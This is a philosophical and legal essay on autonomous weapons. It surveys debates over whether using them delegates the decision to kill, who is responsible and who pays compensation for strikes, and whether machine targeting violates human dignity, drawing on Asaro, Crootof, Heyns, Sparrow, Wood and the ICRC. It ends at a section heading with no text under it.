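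The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, published an article in 2026 about a commander who has ninety seconds to approve a strike that an ally's AI has recommended. He did not build the model and cannot fully audit it, and no published Australian doctrine sets the standard he has to meet. The article suggests that after each such strike, units record which model was used, its confidence level and any doubts about its training data. Such records would make it harder for commanders to claim later that nothing had alarmed them.

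### Consent and price

States have to agree to a war torts regime before it can bind them. Crootof cites the example of pollution across borders, for which governments have negotiated more than a dozen liability treaties, but few have come into force. She thinks weapons may be different, because after a terrible accident people will demand that someone answer for it. Without a tort regime, she argues, courts will stretch criminal law to satisfy them, and governments would probably prefer paying damages to seeing their officers on trial.

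Flight 655 does not support this prediction. The accident was terrible and caused an outcry, but no trial followed, and the United States paid to settle the matter without admitting fault. It still makes such payments. By Crootof's figures, it paid about $32 million to civilians it had harmed in Afghanistan and Iraq, or to their families, between 2001 and the spring of 2007. She takes this as a sign that states might accept a formal duty to pay. But a government that pays voluntarily decides whom to pay and how much, and a tribunal would take that power away.

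States have shown little sign of interest since. ICRC's *Three lessons on the regulation of autonomous weapons systems* (2023) complains that the UN expert group had named state responsibility and individual criminal responsibility as the relevant law but discussed them only superficially. Responsible Statecraft calls for a treaty that imposes liability when AI harms civilians, and for independent investigations like those that follow air crashes. Such a treaty would not have helped the families of the three people killed in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 unless Russia had joined it.

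If states did agree, they might treat compensation as a fee for killing civilians. In the loitering munitions example, strict liability added $5,000 to the cost of each launch. If a munition costs $100,000, that increase would hardly affect a general's decision to use it. The deterrent would be even weaker if the tribunal based compensation on lost earnings, as courts often do, because states would then pay very little for the deaths of poor farmers. Crootof's regime would probably help victims more than it would deter armies.

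This is a good reason to set compensation high, but not a reason to have none. A state that lawfully kills a civilian usually owes nothing now, so even a low payment would be an increase. Deliberate and reckless killings would still be crimes, however much the state paid.

Compensation does not address the objection that the delegation itself is wrong. Asaro's principle applies to every person a machine selects and kills, including an enemy soldier who was a lawful target. Neither version of war torts would compensate that soldier's family, because Crootof is concerned with harm to civilians and, in her view, nobody has wronged the soldier.

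## Whether using an autonomous weapon is delegation at all, 2013–2026

Asaro's principle forbids delegating the decision to kill to a machine. One reply is that nobody ever does this, because a machine can no more receive authority than a rifle can. On this view, an officer who launches an autonomous weapon has made the decision himself and uses the weapon to carry it out. If this is right, Asaro's principle could be true and still forbid nothing that armies do.

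### A sword in the killer's hands

Schmitt (2013) gave an early version of this reply in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, which answered Human Rights Watch's 2012 call for a ban. He opened with Seneca's line that a sword is never a killer but "a tool in the killer's hands".

Schmitt writes that even a fully autonomous weapon is never completely free of humans, because a designer or operator has to program it to work within certain parameters. He knew of no country contemplating a weapon that would hunt people or objects without limits on the area or the type of target. The people who set the limits or chose where to use the weapon are therefore responsible for its attacks. An operator commits a war crime by sending a weapon that cannot tell civilians from combatants into a place where the two mix, but could lawfully send the same weapon against a tank formation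 in a remote desert.

This accounts well for responsibility, but less clearly for the decision. Schmitt suggests that programmers could set a maximum level of civilian harm for attacking a tank, and let the weapon's software raise that level when it finds a concentration of tanks. A human would have written the rule but, as with Arkin's table, nobody would have judged whether these particular tanks were worth these particular lives. Even the Pentagon's advisers on the Defense Science Board, whom Schmitt quotes, describe this as delegation when they refer to the "actions and decisions delegated to the computer".

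Asaro and the defenders of the tool view agree that a machine cannot hold authority, which Asaro thinks passes only to responsible agents. The defenders conclude that nobody who uses an autonomous weapon has delegated anything, but Asaro concludes that people must not try to delegate to one. Even if nothing has been delegated, it does not follow that a human is making the decision. A shopkeeper who leaves her dog in charge has not really delegated anything, because a dog cannot run a shop, but that does not mean she is running it. The duty stated in the abstract of Asaro's 2012 article covers such cases because it forbids giving a machine "the authority or capability" to start using lethal force independently, and a machine can receive a capability. Whether a human has decided enough before the weapon attacks therefore matters more than whether the word "delegation" applies.

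### Weapon, soldier, child or dog

Crootof (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Limits of Analogy*, asks what would follow if lawyers treated an autonomous weapon as something the law already covers. She considers four such analogies and rejects them all.

Whether an autonomous weapon is treated as a weapon or as a soldier matters a great deal, because the law regulates weapons through their design and soldiers through their behaviour. A sentry gun that cannot tell a soldier from a farmer is lawful as a weapon, since an army can put it where there are no farmers, but it would fail as a soldier, because soldiers have to make the distinction themselves. Crootof complains that both sides of the debate switch between the two comparisons when it suits them. Campaigners describe the machines as soldiers without compassion and then propose to ban them as weapons. Their opponents defend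 them as precise weapons and then praise them as soldiers who never get tired or want revenge. She admits that she did the same in her 2015 article.

Switching between comparisons can be reasonable. Crootof says that a self-driving truck might count as a vehicle when a speed limit is applied and as a driver when a court decides who is liable for a crash. Her objection concerns questions that neither comparison answers well.

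The weapon comparison works for most systems now in use, because armies operate them in predictable places or in modes that need human approval. It works less well for legal review, which assumes that a weapon will stay the same after it is approved, because a weapon that learns in the field may change. Crootof mentions several remedies, including short deployments, regular evaluations and resets, and a ban on field learning for selecting and attacking targets. Most of these would need at least new national guidelines. The comparison also doesn't settle how far a person's decision may be, in time and distance, from the death it causes. Landmines and drones already raise this question, and autonomous weapons make it harder to ignore.

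If the weapon is instead treated as a soldier, its army has to train it in the law. But legal training for soldiers presupposes common sense, the ability to apply general rules to new situations, and the basic morality of someone who grew up in a society. Crootof wrote that a machine has only its code and its data, and that algorithms are famously inflexible. Language models have made the claim about inflexibility less convincing, along with Asaro's similar remarks, though the software in a loitering munition may be nothing like a language model. Her other point still holds, which is that armies also rely on the threat of punishment to make soldiers obey the law, and threatening a munition has no effect.

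Child soldiers resemble autonomous weapons in that they act independently and may lack the state of mind that a war crime requires. Sparrow used the comparison to show how there can be no one to hold responsible. Crootof finds that it supplies no usable law. Recruiting a child soldier is itself a war crime, so the commander is already liable, whatever the child does afterwards. Applying the same rule to machines would amount to a ban. States also adopted the rule mainly to protect children from the horrors of war, and machines don't need that protection.

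Crootof thinks animals are the closest match for autonomous weapons. A war dog acts by itself, handlers can train it but cannot teach it the law, and armies cope with its unpredictability by using it for a few narrow tasks. In the Second World War, Soviet trainers taught dogs to carry explosives under German tanks, but practised with their own diesel tanks. On the battlefield, the dogs looked for Soviet tanks because they smelled familiar. Target-recognition software can fail in much the same way if engineers train it on the wrong examples. However, there is hardly any law on animals in combat. The only reference to them that Crootof finds in humanitarian treaties is a ban on booby-traps attached to animals or their carcasses. It is also unclear whom a modern court would hold responsible if a dog blew up a school bus.

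Crootof argues that the weapon comparison understates a machine's independence and the other three exaggerate it. Unlike a soldier, a machine runs on an algorithm that engineers can rewrite, and operators can often switch it to a mode that needs approval. All four comparisons also encourage people to picture a single object. Crootof imagines a network of sensors, unmanned vehicles and central "brains" that can wage war in a new way, even though no component is an autonomous weapon. It would be hard to identify who or what the users of such a network had delegated anything to.

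She concludes that states need additional law on reviewing these systems, training them and compensating for their accidents. She also wants a wider discussion of how much human judgement any attack requires, whatever the weapon. The lawyer Charles Dunlap, whom she cites as an opponent, would rather insist on strict compliance with the existing law of war for every weapon than write special rules for each technology. His approach is sensible for a gun like the Phalanx, but less helpful to a reviewer deciding how often to re-examine a program that changes, because the existing rules don't cover that.

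Crootof writes that autonomous weapons raise moral questions by "partially delegating life and death decisions to algorithms". She therefore does not hold the tool view, although she denies that Asaro's principle is law. "Partially" seems right, but she does not say which part of these decisions is delegated.

### Extending a will or offloading it

Nathan Wood (2026), of Hamburg University of Technology, gives the tool view a more careful philosophical basis in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, which appeared online in November 2025. He argues that machines execute processes rather than decide or act, and that what matters is whether a process carries out what a person wants. The user of a "will-extending" system understands it well enough to foresee roughly what it will do, and knows how to narrow the possible results. With a "will-offloading" system, the user defers to the machine about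 what to do.

In Wood's main example, a soldier wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in grid square D-14 and sends a weapon that can do it. The weapon is off the loop, so nobody can guide it or call it back. Wood still holds that each armoured vehicle it targets is a target because the soldier willed it to be one.

The weapon might mistake a bulldozer for a tank, but the soldier can do much to prevent this. He can send it at night, when nobody is likely to be driving a bulldozer, keep it away from farmland and building sites, or set it to switch itself off after an hour. If it recognises tanks by radar, engine noise and ground vibrations, he can also require confirmation from a camera. Each step rules out some unwanted results. Wood borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules, and the "firing loop", in which a machine applies them. Wood thinks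 meaningful control requires a human only in the policy loop.

Wood compares a soldier whose weapon hits a bulldozer anyway to one who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are shooting. The grenade thrower knows that a civilian might be inside. He controls the grenade, but not everything that follows from throwing it.

Wood thinks a weapon nobody can recall may leave more of the decision to a person than software that only gives advice does. The soldier has to think through the whole engagement before launch, because he cannot correct it afterwards. An analyst who receives a recommendation starts from the machine's answer and may never form her own. If she defers to it, she has offloaded her will even though she approves every strike. Wood does not say that all such software has this effect, since design and training can make a difference.

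The word "every" matters in the D-14 example because, if the soldier wants all the vehicles destroyed, the weapon only has to recognise them and not choose between them. But suppose there are six vehicles and the weapon has one warhead. The soldier has then willed that one vehicle be destroyed, but not which one, and the order in which the sensors find them determines which crew dies. Wood can reply that the soldier accepted all six possibilities. That seems enough to make him responsible, but Asaro wants somebody to have considered the people who die, and this soldier was indifferent between them.

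It is also unclear whose will the weapon extends. The soldier chose the grid square, but engineers chose the radar signature that counts as an armoured vehicle. If the engineers chose wrongly, the weapon acts on their mistake. Wood partly addresses this problem by insisting that users be competent and know what their weapons cannot do.

Wood's standard for control is low in one respect, since he says a man who fires blindly into the air still has meaningful control over his gun, though he is using it criminally. Control in this sense is little help in judging whether an attack is acceptable, so we need other rules for that. Wood more or less agrees. He assumes that users act in good faith, excludes weapons that learn in the field, and says his argument is not necessarily a case for using autonomous weapons.

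### A legal duty that stays with people

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also refuses to treat the machine as an agent, but it reaches much stricter conclusions. Its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, posted in March 2026, states that a human always decides to launch the weapon and carry out the attack, though it notes that some supporters of these weapons describe them as making decisions. It adds that humans must also judge whether the attack is lawful and cannot pass that judgement to a machine process.

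However, the weapon picks its target after the human has finished judging. The ICRC therefore asks every user to assess in advance each strike the weapon might make, over the whole area and period in which it is active. Crootof asked the same of a commander who launches a Harpy.

Lawyers disagree about whether a weapon's strikes on four trucks count as one attack or four, and about whether an attack begins when someone activates the weapon or when the weapon finds a target. The ICRC treats each target as a separate attack and holds that all of them begin at activation. On this view, an officer who releases such a weapon launches four attacks at once and needs a justification for each. He may sometimes consider the military advantage of several strikes together, for instance if he is destroying radars in one air-defence system. Wood points out that an "attack" in law can be a larger concerted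 effort, and he uses this to argue against campaigners who demand control over each strike.

The ICRC proposes limits meant to make this assessment possible. It would allow autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars, because these are likely to remain lawful targets between launch and strike. A civilian truck that soldiers have requisitioned is a lawful target only while they use it, and a truck of the same shape may be carrying a family out of the area. The ICRC's other limits largely follow its 2016 list but add a cap on the number of strikes and a rule that no civilians be present. It likens using an unpredictable weapon to firing blind. In a working paper of August 2026, the ICRC again asked states to restrict targets to objects that are military by nature.

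These limits follow from how little a person can foresee, so they do not depend on the machine being an agent. Treating the weapon as a tool can even make the law stricter, because people are answerable for their choice of tools. The ICRC says that a commander cannot excuse a missed precaution by arguing that the weapon was too fast for anyone to stop. If another weapon would have let someone intervene and spare civilians, the law may require the commander to use that one. Schmitt had similarly held in 2013 that the law forbade an autonomous weapon if one under human control would do the job as well, with less harm to civilians and no significant risk to its operator.

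Stop Killer Robots' *Autonomous weapons and digital dehumanization* (2023) makes the opposite claim, that because sensors determine the object, time and place of an attack, "no person is involved in making the decision to use force". This goes too far, since a person launched the weapon. But the ICRC's statement that a human always decides is true only of the launch, and its paper says that users do not choose the specific target. On its advocacy page, the ICRC warns of "effectively delegating life-and-death decisions to machines". The two positions are compatible, because a person can keep the whole legal duty without choosing who will die.

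### Three orders

Suppose enemy tanks have entered a valley, and an officer can give a weapon one of three orders.

| Order | What the officer has decided | What the order leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| This vehicle, now | Which vehicle to attack, where and when | Whether the missile hits, and what comes near the vehicle in the last seconds |
| Any tank of this type in this valley for ten minutes | The type of target, the area and the time limit | Which tank, its exact position, who is beside it, and whether its crew is giving up |
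| Any threat in this province for a week | That the weapon may attack in this province during this week | What counts as a threat, how many attacks there will be, on whom and in what circumstances |

Everyone describes the first order the same way. The officer has seen the tank and locked a missile on to it, so Asaro would say that the missile carries out a decision already made. Crootof would call the missile semi-autonomous, because a human selected the target. A car might still drive up beside the tank while the missile is in the air, but that could happen with an artillery shell too.

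They disagree about the order to attack any tank in the valley. Suppose there are six tanks, five in the open and one beside a farmhouse, and the weapon has one warhead. Schmitt and Wood could say that the officer decided to destroy a tank of this type and that all six fit the description. By Asaro's definition the weapon is autonomous, because no human made a specific decision about the tank it destroys or the crew it kills. He would have to call this delegation, however well the officer knows the valley. For Crootof, the weapon selected the target, so the officer delegated part of the decision. She would still think the launch lawful if the officer understood the weapon and had considered what it might find.

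For example, suppose an attack on the tank beside the farmhouse would kill six civilians, an attack on any other tank would kill none, and the weapon is equally likely to find each tank first. On average, a launch then kills one civilian. An officer who considers only the average might accept an average of one death to destroy a tank. On the ICRC's reasoning, he may not rely on the average, because every possible strike has to be proportionate, and killing six civilians to destroy one tank may well be excessive. He can avoid the problem by excluding the area around the farmhouse from the attack. He has then judged for himself whether destroying a tank justifies killing those six people, and the weapon only has to recognise tanks.

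The order to attack any threat in the province is different in kind, because no sensor can measure whether something is a threat. Either someone has translated "threat" into a target profile in advance, or the software determines what is threatening without one. In the first case, that person set the policy, and the officer may hardly know what it is. Asaro would compare the order to a colonel telling a captain to hold the province, except that the captain can be held responsible for what he does. Crootof would object to the order for the same reason she would object to a month-long mission, and would call it unlawful at least until machines can judge proportionality.

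Schmitt would probably say that the officer has misused a tool and, if civilians live in the province, may have committed a war crime. That seems right, but "misused" is an odd word for a tool the officer has not aimed at anything in particular. Wood's terms fit better. The officer cannot foresee the results, so the weapon does not extend his will. He has offloaded the decision about whom to fight, although Wood's examples of offloading are mostly advisory software.

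This suggests that delegation becomes a problem when the user leaves open more than questions of fact. In the valley, the weapon only has to determine whether an object is a tank of a certain type, and the officer has already decided what should happen if it is. In the province, the order also leaves open what should count as a reason to attack. The tool view is convincing in the first case but fails in the second, because the user has made no decision for the tool to carry out.

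Asaro could fairly object that the facts in the valley are not enough either. If the crew is climbing out with raised hands, the object is still a tank of the right type, but nobody should fire at them. A question of fact can replace a person's judgement only if the answer settles everything the person ought to have considered. This is more often true of an unmanned radar than of a crewed tank.

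## Human dignity and the targeting of people, 2013–2026

Suppose an autonomous weapon finds and kills an enemy soldier who is alone in open country, neither wounded nor surrendering, with no civilians for miles. The attack breaks no rule of distinction or proportionality, and there is no mistake for anyone to answer for. Many opponents of autonomous weapons still think that whoever sent the weapon has wronged this soldier, because a machine chose him as a target. They usually call the wrong a violation of his dignity.

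Much of the literature starts from Christof Heyns, a South African human rights lawyer who was the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions. In a 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council, he asked whether it is inherently wrong to let machines decide whom to kill, even if they obey the law and save lives on average. If it is, he wrote, no level of technical competence can justify it. He argued mainly that a human being somewhere has to decide to use lethal force and take responsibility for each death, which machines cannot do because they lack "morality and mortality". He also pointed out that people let machines act as line judges in sport but not as judges in court.

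Asaro had already appealed to dignity in 2012, and Heyns devoted a book chapter to it in 2016. Heyns's 2017 article, *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, drew on the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, which, unlike the European human rights convention, makes dignity an explicit right. Heyns argued that a soldier whom the enemy may lawfully kill still has this right, and that a machine acting without meaningful human control violates it. His article makes several complaints that need to be considered separately because they face different objections.

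### Reduced to data

Heyns writes that an autonomous weapon reduces the people it attacks to zeros and ones, and so to objects that somebody wants destroyed. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019), by Maya Brehm, explains that this happens because no sensor can detect that someone is a combatant. The weapon has to detect "proxy indicators" instead, such as an outline or a gesture, and attack whoever matches the target profile that engineers have built from them.

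Reducing a person to data does not seem wrong by itself. A hospital scanner also turns patients into numbers, and they don't feel insulted. Human soldiers use profiles too, since the law lets them attack people for belonging to an enemy army, and a gunner may know his targets only as a map reference. Heyns seems to object to the absence of a person who looks past the data, rather than to the data itself. A sniper ordered to shoot men in a certain uniform also sees a man, and might notice that he is crying.

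The choice of data used to target people can be wrong in itself. Brehm cites "signature strikes", drone attacks on groups of men whose identities were unknown but who had characteristics associated with terrorism. Critics objected that these strikes left civilian men of military age with less protection than other civilians. A profile based on age or sex is especially hard to justify because a man cannot change his age the way a soldier can take off his insignia. Human crews carried out these strikes, so automation did not cause the problem.

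Brehm also distrusts the usual way of making profiles safer, which is to clear an area and treat anyone left in it as a target. Crootof defended the Korean border gun in roughly this way. The law presumes that a person is a civilian when there is doubt, but Brehm fears people inside such zones would have to prove they are not targets. This is a good objection on behalf of civilians, but it doesn't apply to soldiers in open country.

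### Nobody to appeal to

Heyns's strongest objection is that the targets of a machine have no way, "futile or not", of appealing to their enemy's humanity. He gives the example of Franz Stigler, a German pilot who came across a damaged Allied bomber in December 1943. Shooting it down would have qualified Stigler for a Knight's Cross, but he escorted it to safety so that other German planes would not fire on it. Heyns accepts that most people under attack have no real chance of such mercy, but thinks it matters that they can hope for it.

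One reply is that people cannot appeal to a shell or a mine either. Rob Sparrow takes this reply seriously in *Robots and Respect*. He starts from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's idea that even in war, people must treat those they attack as persons, so that some relationship between human beings remains. This relationship is missing if the robot makes the decision, but if the robot is a tool, the relationship is between its targets and the officer who launched it. An officer who fires a cruise missile at distant coordinates probably does not know who is there, and someone who lays a mine cannot know who will step on it, because that is not yet settled. If these people can respect their victims, it is not clear why an officer who launches an autonomous weapon cannot. Sparrow adds that the comparison may only make people more uneasy about mines.

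Haiden (2025), in *Non-conscious on conscious violence*, frames the whole problem as violence by something without consciousness against someone who has it. If that is what makes an attack wrong, an ordinary landmine is already a clear case.

Heyns can accept that shells offer no hope of mercy and still object to removing that hope from the rest of war. How much chance of mercy a target loses then depends on what the army would otherwise have used. A man in a trench loses nothing if an autonomous drone replaces a shell, because nobody at the gun could have seen him. If it replaces a drone whose operator watches a video feed, he loses a small chance that the operator would have pitied and spared him. Engineers might enable the autonomous drone to recognise surrender, which would restore part of his chance of being spared, but not the part that depends on pity.

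In his Defense One essay, Patrick Lin asks whether respect is a real requirement or only "a romantic notion". Nobody requires soldiers to reflect on the gravity of what they do each time they pull the trigger, few think about the enemy's hopes and fears, and some are openly racist. Someone killed by a soldier who never thought about him has received no more respect than someone killed by a machine. Heyns therefore needs to say that people have a right to face someone who could consider them, whether or not he does. That is coherent, but it makes the right worth much less to the person who has it. A soldier who faces a hardened and hostile enemy might reasonably prefer a machine that recognises raised hands as surrender.

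### Whose dignity

Heyns also thinks that autonomous weapons harm the dignity of the people who use them, or in whose name an army uses them. On this view, dignity includes making moral choices and being responsible for the results, and a country that leaves its killing to machines gives up both. Asaro goes further in ICRAC's *Statement on Ethical Considerations in Open Informal Meeting at UNGA 1st Committee* (2025), which he delivered at the United Nations. He said that all of humanity suffers the loss when someone violates human dignity, and that this explains why slavery, torture and the bombing of children disgust people who are not the victims.

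The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher thinks that only individuals have dignity, and he calls talk of the dignity of the species inflationary. Even if he is wrong, a loss to humanity cannot be the basic objection to autonomous weapons. If torture degrades everyone, it does so because of what it does to the victim. Asaro must likewise show that the machine wrongs the soldier it kills before he can argue that the killing also wrongs the rest of humanity.

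Heyns's point about the users is more independent, because it is partly a prediction. In his 2013 report, he credited the founding of the United Nations to leaders who had personally taken the main military decisions of the world wars. In 2017 he warned that if machines did the killing, people would have less reason to work to prevent war. He may be right, but the historical evidence is mixed. Hitler and many of his generals had fought in the First World War and still started the Second.

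### Whether dignity is too vague

Ariadna Pop, a philosopher who works as a Swiss diplomat, argued on the ICRC's law blog in 2018 that campaigners use "dignity" mostly to stop the conversation. She considered two philosophical accounts of the concept. In the first, which comes from Kant, dignity is the unconditional value that people have because they can govern themselves. Killing someone with an autonomous weapon destroys that capacity, but so does killing them with a rifle. In the second, developed by Jeremy Waldron, dignity is a high rank that all humans now share, so being killed by something of lower rank could be considered degrading. Pop replied that a virus would then violate its victim's dignity too. She concluded that people should stop using the concept in this debate, at least until they agree on what it means.

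The example of the virus doesn't settle the question, because nobody sends a virus. The Romans threw condemned people of low status to wild beasts, while those of higher rank usually got a quicker and less shameful death. A man killed by a lion in the arena has been insulted by the people who put him there, but a man killed by a lion in the forest has not been insulted at all. If autonomous weapons are degrading, it is probably likewise because of what their users choose to do to someone.

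A society's conventions partly determine what counts as an insult, and Sparrow bases his own case on this. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes him no suffering, yet it is a war crime because it expresses contempt for his humanity. What people count as mutilation can change, but the duty to respect the dead changes much less. Sparrow thinks the widespread revulsion at killer robots shows that sending one to kill somebody is disrespectful by present conventions. On this basis, which he admits is weaker than critics might like, he supports a treaty banning the weapons as evil in themselves.

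Sparrow can answer the objection about mines and missiles, because conventions need not be consistent. His argument also depends on continued revulsion at autonomous weapons. If soldiers and civilians got used to them, as they have to long-range artillery, the weapons would no longer be disrespectful in his sense.

In *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, the computer scientist Amanda Sharkey (2019) reviews the dispute and finds several accounts on which autonomous weapons violate dignity. Birnbacher, for example, lists basic rights that dignity implies, including a minimum quality of life and freedom from severe suffering, and accepts that constant dread of attack could violate the dignity of civilians. But a remotely controlled drone can cause the same dread. Amanda Sharkey concludes that autonomous weapons are against human dignity, though not uniquely so, and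 that dignity is "not the most compelling" reason to ban them. She argues that opponents should combine it with arguments about law, technology and global stability.

She gives an example of how vague the word "dignity" can be. When scientists called for a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university, over its weapons research, its president promised that the university would do nothing "counter to human dignity". She notes that this promise could exclude all military research, or only research on weapons that break the law.

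Amanda Sharkey finds one argument most convincing: machines cannot reliably tell civilians from combatants and are unlikely to learn to do so. Every improvement in recognition software weakens this argument, so it is more useful to campaigners in the short run than to anyone who wants a permanent principle. Heyns and Asaro turn to dignity because they want an objection that would still hold after such improvements.

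### When dignity favours the machine

In *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, Leonard Kahn (2022) accepts that dignity matters in this debate but argues that it sometimes requires armies to use autonomous weapons. He calls this view "Restrictionism", in contrast to the "Prohibitionism" of Asaro and others. On his account, an action in a just war meets the basic standard of respect if it is militarily necessary, distinguishes combatants from noncombatants, does not target noncombatants, and minimises incidental harm to them. He holds that a machine can meet this standard if it behaves as a responsible soldier would.

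Kahn tests this by imagining an officer who has to capture a position. In the first case, the only soldiers available would probably attack civilians, whereas an advanced autonomous weapon would very rarely do so. Kahn thinks the officer may send the weapon, and must send it if capturing the position would also prevent large-scale assaults on the dignity of other civilians. In the last case, a disciplined company is also available, but the weapon is even more accurate. Kahn thinks the officer must still choose the weapon unless there is some other reason not to.

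He grants, for the sake of argument, that sending a machine expresses contempt for enemy soldiers, as if they were vermin. But he distinguishes basic dignity, which torture and enslavement violate, from less fundamental kinds. He argues that contempt for combatants violates only the less fundamental kinds, while failing to protect civilians probably violates basic dignity, so protecting them takes priority.

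Kahn's first two cases are persuasive, given that the officer has no third option, such as a machine that a person supervises. The last is weaker because a careful soldier who mistakes a woman for a fighter in the dark does not treat her with contempt, as soldiers who deliberately shoot civilians do. She suffers a terrible harm, which may be a good reason to use the more accurate weapon, but it is not obviously an indignity. Kahn comes close to treating dignity as a count of civilian deaths. He also gives too little support for his ranking, which he says he puts forward "rather dogmatically".

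Civilians might agree with him about which weapon to use. Sparrow discusses Brian Williams's claim that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone strikes to the Pakistani army's far more destructive ground operations. Sparrow compares such consent to coercion, because the civilians are choosing between two threats that others have imposed on them. He is right that their preference does not justify the attacks, but it is still relevant to which threat they should face if someone is going to impose one.

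Heyns had foreseen the objection that his principle could lead to more deaths. He replied that human rights law forbids torture even if it would save people, and that it limits mass surveillance even though surveillance can expose terrorist plots. The surveillance comparison is useful because people accept a little more danger in return for privacy. But they mostly accept it for themselves, whereas civilians in a war zone would run the extra risk for the sake of a soldier's dignity.

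Kahn concludes that research on these weapons should continue and that concern for dignity should guide how engineers develop them. But in July 2022 he thought the weapons would outperform well-trained and conscientious soldiers in few situations, if any.

### Values that are not numbers

Asaro delivered the statement for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control on 13 May 2025, at an informal meeting on autonomous weapons held under the General Assembly. He broadly followed the ICRC's proposal to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. He said that accuracy is not enough to justify using force, and that someone also has to understand the reasons for it and its possible consequences.

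Asaro would allow weapons to select targets autonomously if the targets are military objects by nature, such as military vehicles and installations, under rules that ensure humans can safely supervise. He would not allow this for civilian objects, even when an army is using them and the law permits an attack, because judging proportionality requires comparing values. An officer who wants to destroy a bridge has to weigh its value to the operation and the overall strategy against its value to the families who cross it to reach a hospital. Asaro says that such values are not numerical by nature, so any number a programmer assigns to them is arbitrary. He considers it worse to train software to learn them from data, because people then give up responsibility for deciding what the values should be.

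This is a good reason not to let a machine decide about the bridge, but it does not support the line Asaro draws. A tank beside a farmhouse is a military object by nature, and attacking it requires the same weighing. The argument instead supports a ban on automated attacks wherever civilians, or things they value, are at risk. Asaro presumably expects the human supervisor to deal with the farmhouse.

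He then turns to weapons that target people. To build one, engineers must write a target profile that represents human beings. He concedes that, in law, soldiers on foot might count as military objects by nature, like tanks. But he thinks that designing a weapon around such a profile would "pre-authorize" the moral judgement to take their lives. He also fears that if people accept this on the battlefield, they will accept it more easily elsewhere.

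Heyns had made a similar complaint about decisions to kill "in the abstract". He compared autonomous weapons to a mandatory death penalty, which forces a judge to impose death on everyone who meets certain criteria, and to a German law that let the defence minister order the shooting down of a hijacked airliner. Germany's Constitutional Court struck the law down in 2006, partly because it violated the passengers' dignity. The German case supports his argument less than he suggests, because the court objected to killing innocent passengers and said that shooting down an aircraft with only the attackers aboard would not violate their dignity. Enemy soldiers, though not hijackers, are more like the attackers than like the passengers.

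The death penalty is the better comparison, because a legislature that makes it mandatory stops anyone from considering the individual. But commanders also authorise killing in advance. A sentry ordered to shoot any armed man who crosses a line applies a judgement that somebody else made earlier, though the sentry, unlike an autonomous weapon, can refuse.

Asaro ended with a remark by Heyns: "War without reflection is mechanical slaughter." Heyns made it when presenting his report in 2013, according to UN News' *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots*.

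### What changed after 2012

In 2012, Asaro wanted a human decision before every use of lethal force, though he was willing to discuss exempting defences against missiles, which carry no crew. The 2025 statement allows automated attacks on military vehicles, which usually have crews, so people may die without anyone having made a decision about them in particular. It could even allow a weapon like the Harpy, if someone were able to supervise it.

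In another respect, Asaro's new position is wider. The 2012 principle concerned lethal force, so it hardly applied to a machine that destroys an empty bridge. Asaro now objects to that as well, because of the bridge's value to other people.

The statement is not entirely consistent. Asaro also said that any life lost through an algorithm's decision is "by definition" taken arbitrarily. If so, the tank's crew die arbitrarily too, and he should not allow the attack. He could reply that the supervisor decides, but if the supervisor has to judge every attack, the weapon is hardly targeting autonomously. If the supervisor only has a veto, some crews will die because nobody used it. Asaro was speaking for a committee and looking for rules that states might accept, so the compromise may be political rather than a change in his moral view.

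### The tank and the infantry

Asaro argues that intention makes an important moral difference between targeting people and targeting a tank while accepting that people inside it may die. He holds that killing in war is justified only as a means of reducing the enemy's ability to use force. In his view, a machine that hunts tanks is meant to remove a threat, while one that hunts infantry is meant to destroy human beings.

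Intention cannot support Asaro's distinction. One test of intention is whether the attacker would be satisfied if everyone lived. If a tank's crew jump clear just before the missile hits, the attacker still gets what he wanted. The same is true if an infantryman under fire from an autonomous gun throws away his rifle and raises his hands, and the gun stops, because the attacker wanted one fewer enemy able to fight. So an army can aim at infantry as a threat, and the law already requires it to stop once they surrender. Many anti-tank weapons, meanwhile, work largely by killing the crew or setting off the ammunition around them, so the crew's deaths are hardly a side effect. Human riflemen also aim directly at people, and Asaro does not think they all violate human dignity.

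The risk to civilians is a better basis. Civilians rarely drive tanks, but a man with a rifle may be a hunter or a policeman. Machines can misjudge objects too. Sparrow gives the example of a warship so badly damaged that the whole crew is busy keeping it afloat. It is no longer a threat but may look normal on radar. Still, a rule that allowed attacks on tanks and forbade attacks on people would prevent many mistakes and be easy to state. Its justification would weaken as recognition improved, however, and the risk to civilians gives no reason to spare a soldier alone in open country.

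If dignity requires a moral agent to consider each person who may die, the crew of a targeted tank have as strong a claim to that consideration as targeted infantry. Heyns thinks people who die incidentally are even more clearly reduced to objects than those whom the weapon targets. He also does not rule out every weapon that targets people. He suggests that an army might keep meaningful control over a weapon sent into a building solely to kill one commander, if a human has identified the man and the strike follows soon after launch.

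Heyns's complaint that the target has nobody to appeal to gives Asaro some support. Someone shooting at infantry can often see them and might hold back, a chance they lose when a machine takes over. A tank's crew lose less, because an attacker usually sees only the tank. Automating attacks on infantry is therefore worse on average than automating attacks on tanks. But the difference is one of degree, and it disappears where the alternative was artillery, since artillery crews usually can't see the people they fire at.

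Asaro would need something like Sparrow's conventions to draw a firm line. States have drawn such lines before, as Article 36 points out. They have restricted the use of exploding bullets and incendiary weapons against people, and they treat antipersonnel mines differently from other mines. They could similarly agree that people must not be the subject of a target profile. The line would then rest partly on agreement, so states that refused to agree would not be overlooking a moral fact that others could see.

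Brehm supports a ban on targeting people but thinks it would not be enough, because weapons aimed at objects also kill the people in and around them. Under Asaro's rules, the crew of a targeted tank have to rely on whoever supervises the weapon, and Asaro does not say how closely that person must watch.

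## Whether human approval keeps the decision human, 2009–2026

In many targeting systems, software proposes a target and an officer presses a button to approve it. Crootof would call such a weapon semi-autonomous, but she and Asaro both think pressing the button is not enough. An officer who has ten seconds and only the information the software provides has hardly decided anything.

### The button-presser

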